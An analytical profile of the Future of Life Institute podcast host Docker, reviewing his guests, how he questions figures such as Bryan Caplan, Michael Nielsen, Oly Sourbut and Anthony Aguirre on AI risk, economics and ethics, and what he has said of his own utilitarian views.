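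The guests varied less in their opinions than in where they worked. Going by FLI's notes and titles, none of the 22 disputed that AI poses extreme risks. Wildeford argued against two common reasons for doubting AI's importance. Javorsky challenged the industry claim that superintelligence will cure cancer. She argued that the main obstacles are the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives, which weakens one of the arguments for building superintelligence quickly.

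The Future of Life Institute says on Docker's profile page that guests discuss "the risks and opportunities of powerful technologies" and how to shape their impact for the better. That purpose doesn't commit the show to debating whether the risks are real, so it can reasonably spend most of its time with people who take them seriously. But it has paid much less attention to the opportunities. Only two of the 23 interviews, those with Sourbut and Javorsky, were mainly about beneficial uses of AI, and much of Javorsky's was about exaggerated promises.

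Robin Hanson, a longstanding critic of the idea that AI will suddenly race ahead of humanity, appeared twice in 2022. In 2024, Dan Faggella discussed whether people should eventually create AGI as a "worthy successor". In May 2025, the Future of Life Institute released an interview with Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI. That October, Maya Ackerman, head of the AI company WaveAI, argued that alignment training can make AI less creative.

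All four appeared before 2026. None of the known 2026 guests is comparable, though the show may have released other episodes between mid-June and late September. The 2026 guests disagreed mostly about remedies. Miotti wanted a ban, Bullock wanted governments to prepare without committing themselves too early, and Toscano wanted AI companies to answer to families.

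## What Docker asks and what Docker believes

On the podcast's home page, the Future of Life Institute credits Docker with "thoughtful curiosity" and "creating space for nuanced discussions". In the transcripts, he asks how large an effect would be, why people disagree about it and how anyone could find out who is right. He usually raises an objection, follows it up once at most and moves on. On ethics, however, he has argued for his own views.

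### Bryan Caplan, a sceptic of extreme risk

Docker interviewed the economist Bryan Caplan in February 2022. Caplan doubts most of the dangers that FLI works on and is best known for defending open borders, under which anyone could take a job anywhere. In the transcript from the Utilitarian Podcast, he said that a worker who moves from Haiti to the United States can earn 10 or 20 times as much, because the same person produces far more there. When Docker asked for "a sense of the magnitude of the gains", Caplan said economists typically estimate that open borders would double the world's production.

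Docker then described two worlds, one on its current path and one in which Caplan set all economic policy, and asked how much richer the second would be in 2100. Caplan said three times richer, then raised his estimate to five times before he finished answering. Docker asked what a fivefold increase would look like, but not why the estimate had grown. Caplan illustrated the claim, without adding evidence for it, by comparing an average income of about $200,000 with $40,000 on the current path.

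Docker also told Caplan that it was hard to find an objection he hadn't already addressed, and asked why people still disagreed with him. Caplan said that people over 30 rarely change their minds about anything important, and that some answers appeal to people emotionally whether or not they are true. He attributed the disagreement to other people's psychology and left out the possibility that he was wrong. Docker then raised that possibility by asking how much weight to give a cautious attitude, since even without a clear counterargument "there might be something we have missed".

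Caplan accepted caution as a default for people who haven't heard the arguments. For everyone else, he thought it was a reason to examine radical ideas closely, not to reject them. Docker didn't challenge this, but he returned to the point when they compared buying malaria nets with trying to improve economic policy in poor countries. He said he would be afraid of "missing some local knowledge" and doing unintended harm. Caplan replied that reformers should start with the most obviously bad policies, such as India's restrictions on tall buildings.

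Docker pressed harder on automation. He asked Caplan whether the government should pay everyone a universal basic income if people could no longer compete with AI and robots at almost any job, including economics research. Caplan answered that history gives "zero support" to the idea that automation ends employment, because displaced workers have always found other work. Docker pointed out that workers had moved from fields to factories to offices, and asked where they would go if machines could do everything.

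Caplan agreed that this was a separate question. He suggested that someone a tenth as productive as a robot could earn a tenth as much, which might be plenty in such a rich world. He opposed a universal payment even if human wages fell to zero, as they did for most horses, because people who own land or shares wouldn't need it. He preferred to direct help to those who did.

The follow-up showed that Caplan's confidence about jobs came from past trends. In the extreme case, he objected to paying everyone, not to helping people who could no longer earn a living. Docker didn't ask what would happen to the one-tenth wage if robots became very cheap.

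Docker put together a case for world government as a way to reduce the risk of human extinction. Protection from engineered pandemics or unsafe AI is a public good, meaning everyone benefits whether or not they pay, so separate countries may provide too little of it. A world government could provide it but might turn totalitarian, a trade-off he had also discussed with Neil Sinhababu in the previous episode. Caplan thought creating one would probably take a third world war, and added that a tyranny with no rival countries might last for thousands of years. When Docker suggested the European Union as a sign of peaceful centralisation, Caplan said the number of countries had grown over 50 years and that the United Nations achieves little.

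Caplan also called worrying about AI while nuclear weapons exist "a strange allocation of mental resources". Docker asked whether his objection was that such risks lack a reference class, a set of comparable past cases from which to estimate a probability. Caplan said their reference class was fanciful scenarios, such as immortality and invisibility, few of which have come true. Docker then asked about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Caplan said a market giving a 10% chance of very serious AI risk would change his mind a lot.

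Docker got Caplan, a sceptic, to name evidence that would change his mind, which is more useful than further argument. But he didn't challenge some weak points in Caplan's case. Caplan's list of fanciful ideas included human flight and trips to the Moon, so calling an idea fanciful doesn't justify dismissing it. Caplan also argued that a country releasing an engineered germ would endanger its own people and invite a nuclear attack. Those risks may deter governments, but the argument doesn't cover laboratory accidents or small groups with nothing to lose.

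Docker later asked how someone without a doctorate should decide whether minimum wages destroy jobs, when the textbook answer is yes but the research and surveys of economists are inconclusive. Caplan recommended starting with the textbook, checking it against common sense and then looking at a wide range of evidence. Docker asked whether common sense should count for more than the empirical studies. Caplan said yes, for people who are honest with themselves, though he admitted that people can pass off their ideology as common sense.

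### Similar questions at FLI

Docker asked many similar questions in *Could Powerful AI Break Our Fragile World?*, a June 2025 interview with Michael Nielsen, who has written a series of essays on AI risk. Nielsen argued that any deep understanding of nature gives people the power to build and to destroy. Physicists discovered the neutron only 13 years before the bombing of Hiroshima, and he doubted they had such a weapon in mind.

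Docker put the case for optimism to Nielsen. Societies have adapted to other risky technologies by regulating them after something went wrong, so "why would advanced AI be different?" Nielsen agreed that this often works very well. An early jet airliner, the Comet, had several fatal crashes, which gave other manufacturers a strong reason to make their aircraft safer. But institutions have struggled with nuclear weapons and climate change, and he thought AI was more like those cases because it could give individuals enormously dangerous abilities.

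Docker then asked about incentives, saying that selling a dangerous product isn't profitable in the long run, yet companies and countries seem to be racing to build advanced AI. He also asked how people could tell a world heading for disaster from one heading for great benefits if the two look alike at first. Nielsen compared the problem to guessing in 1930 how destructive a nuclear weapon might be, when plausible estimates could have differed by a factor of a million. Nielsen admitted that he hadn't fully answered the question, and Docker moved on to AI alignment without asking it again.

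Nielsen argued that alignment research has sped up the race by making chatbots more attractive to consumers and governments. Docker asked what an alignment researcher should do instead, much as he had asked Caplan how best to spend a million dollars. Nielsen also said that very well-informed people had once doubted that nuclear weapons would work, which is a reply to Caplan's point about fanciful scenarios that Docker hadn't given in 2022.

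In an FLI interview, Docker and Joseph Carlsmith, a returning guest from the Utilitarian Podcast, also talked at length about how to judge evidence. The Institute's chapter list includes "What will change people's minds?", "AI benchmarks versus real-world AI" and "AI doomer epistemology", the last about how people who expect an AI catastrophe form their beliefs.

### Oly Sourbut on human reasoning

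Oly Sourbut of the Future of Life Foundation appeared on the podcast in early 2026 to discuss how AI could improve human judgment. The Future of Life Institute's *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better (with Oly Sourbut)* lists fact-checking, scenario planning and better coordination among the possible uses. A detailed summary on the website Video Highlight gives more of the argument but doesn't identify the speakers.

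One problem they discussed was the slowness of Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts and favours notes that people on opposing sides find useful. Writing and rating a note can take hours or days, and a false claim may have spread widely by then. AI could help people write and assess notes faster while leaving the final vote to them.

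It is harder to see how people could stay central to decisions as AI improves. According to Video Highlight, the conversation included a prediction that automation will prevail in the medium to long term because machines don't get tired. The proposed response was to build trustworthy systems and choose carefully what to hand over to them. Developers could test AI for "epistemic virtues", such as thoroughness and making its sources easy to check. Such tests would help people decide which systems to trust, but wouldn't by themselves give people time to check every decision a much faster system makes.

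Docker and Sourbut also discussed whether people want such tools, since social media rewards engagement more than truth. One answer was that demand already exists in government, with an example from a conversation with a member of Parliament. They considered what happens to junior staff if experienced professionals give routine work to AI instead of to apprentices.

These are real objections to Sourbut's programme, but without speaker labels nobody can credit them to Docker. One of the two also admitted that relying on Claude or Gemini had eroded their writing skills, but the speaker could equally have been Docker or Sourbut.

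### Interviews with FLI's chief executive

Anthony Aguirre helps run the organisation that employs Docker, which makes him a difficult guest to challenge. In May 2026 he presented his essay series *A Better Path for AI*. The Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* outlines his argument, describing four races: to capture people's attention, to win their emotional attachment, to automate their work and to build superintelligence. Aguirre argued that these races can concentrate power and leave people with less control over their lives. He wants developers to build AI tools for particular purposes and keep them under meaningful human control. His plan also includes legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

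There is no transcript of Docker's questions. He and Aguirre spent about ten minutes on guardrails and verification, seven on agents and accountability, and eight on international cooperation. Each subject raises an obvious difficulty for the plan. For instance, a tool that can do long tasks by itself starts to look like an agent, and a country that builds only tools may fear falling behind one that doesn't stop there. But none of the chapter titles mentions an objection, although several did in the previous episode, with Charlie Bullock.

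The Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025), an earlier interview about another of Aguirre's essays, provides better evidence of Docker challenging a guest. Aguirre again favoured tools over AGI, and one ten-minute chapter is titled "Why isn't alignment enough?" This is a serious question for Aguirre, because the case against building AGI would be weaker if developers could reliably make it do what people intend.

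Another chapter of about the same length is "Do reasoning models undermine compute governance?" Compute governance means controlling AI through the computing power it needs, for instance by monitoring large training runs. Reasoning models get some of their ability from extra computation while answering, so rules that cover only training may miss it. A nine-minute chapter on "Disagreement about AI" comes later. The episode spent about 20 minutes on two difficulties with the guest's position, though the titles don't show who raised each one or how hard Docker pressed.

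The notes for that episode are less independent. They identify Aguirre as FLI's executive director, his title at the time, and present his thesis as fact, stating that unchecked development of such systems "will almost inevitably lead to human replacement". The 2026 notes attribute the argument to Aguirre.

Docker may have missed two questions that Aguirre's episode of another podcast, Clearer Thinking, covered. One was whether anything important requires general intelligence, and the other was whether making AI models open-source is a good idea. Both matter to Aguirre's plan. If some major benefits require general systems, a policy of building only tools would give them up. Once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can modify it, which makes access limits hard to enforce. Neither question appears in the chapter titles of the two FLI interviews, though either could have come up in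 a broader chapter.

### Docker's stated views

Docker gave the fullest account of his own beliefs to Caplan, in a dispute about utilitarianism. The theory seems to require people to give away nearly all their spare wealth. Caplan observed that even very conscientious utilitarians don't do this, and concluded that they don't find the theory convincing either. Docker replied that trying to maximise wellbeing at every moment might defeat its own purpose, and that taking some time off could be better.

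His main reply relied on moral realism, the view that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks of them. He said suffering is bad whether or not people find it too demanding to relieve. He compared this to cosmology, where nobody would reject a theory of an enormous universe because exploring it would take too long.

Caplan answered that the only way to test a moral theory is to see whether it gives believable answers in hypothetical cases. Docker rejected the method, and said he had already spent hours arguing about it with the philosopher Michael Huemer. He trusted the experience of suffering more than intuitions about such cases. "I do actually accept the view that we directly experience badness," he said, and he compared badness to a colour. He believed people form the concept of badness from their experience of pain. His position is close to that of Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, the first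 guest on his show.

Caplan then said that Hitler's suffering would be good. Docker thought that strong feelings about Hitler distort people's judgment, and asked Caplan to consider the pain apart from any further effects. Caplan pointed out that this was the kind of thought experiment Docker had just rejected.

Docker didn't answer the charge. He said he was generally interested in utilitarianism as a way to make ethics systematic and predict what people will consider wrong in a hundred years. Caplan asked whether he would change his mind if a prediction market forecast that people would disagree with him. Docker said that would lower his confidence in utilitarianism, then added the condition that people would have to be better informed and more rational by then. He was therefore open to evidence against the theory, but not the kind most of its critics offer.

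In January 2024 Docker was a guest on the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope Podcast. The institute reports that he was excited about the future despite existential risks from AI. He hoped that mental health would improve greatly, with people able to manage their own wellbeing easily and be both happy and productive. He also looked forward to technologies that would let people explore consciousness and have new kinds of experience.

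Docker found the far future hard to picture and compared the gap to the one between the Stone Age and the present. His hopes fit the importance he had given to felt experience in 2022. His optimism may partly reflect the show, which the Foresight Institute created to collect positive visions of the future.

The closest Docker came to a later statement of his beliefs was in the Nielsen interview in June 2025, when he said that companies and countries seemed to be racing towards advanced AI, perhaps "without thinking long and hard" about the consequences. He was setting out one side of a question, so this is weaker evidence of his beliefs than what he told Caplan, and it doesn't show a change since 2024. He never gave a probability of catastrophe or a date for AGI in these interviews, or said whether he supports FLI's proposals to restrict AGI.
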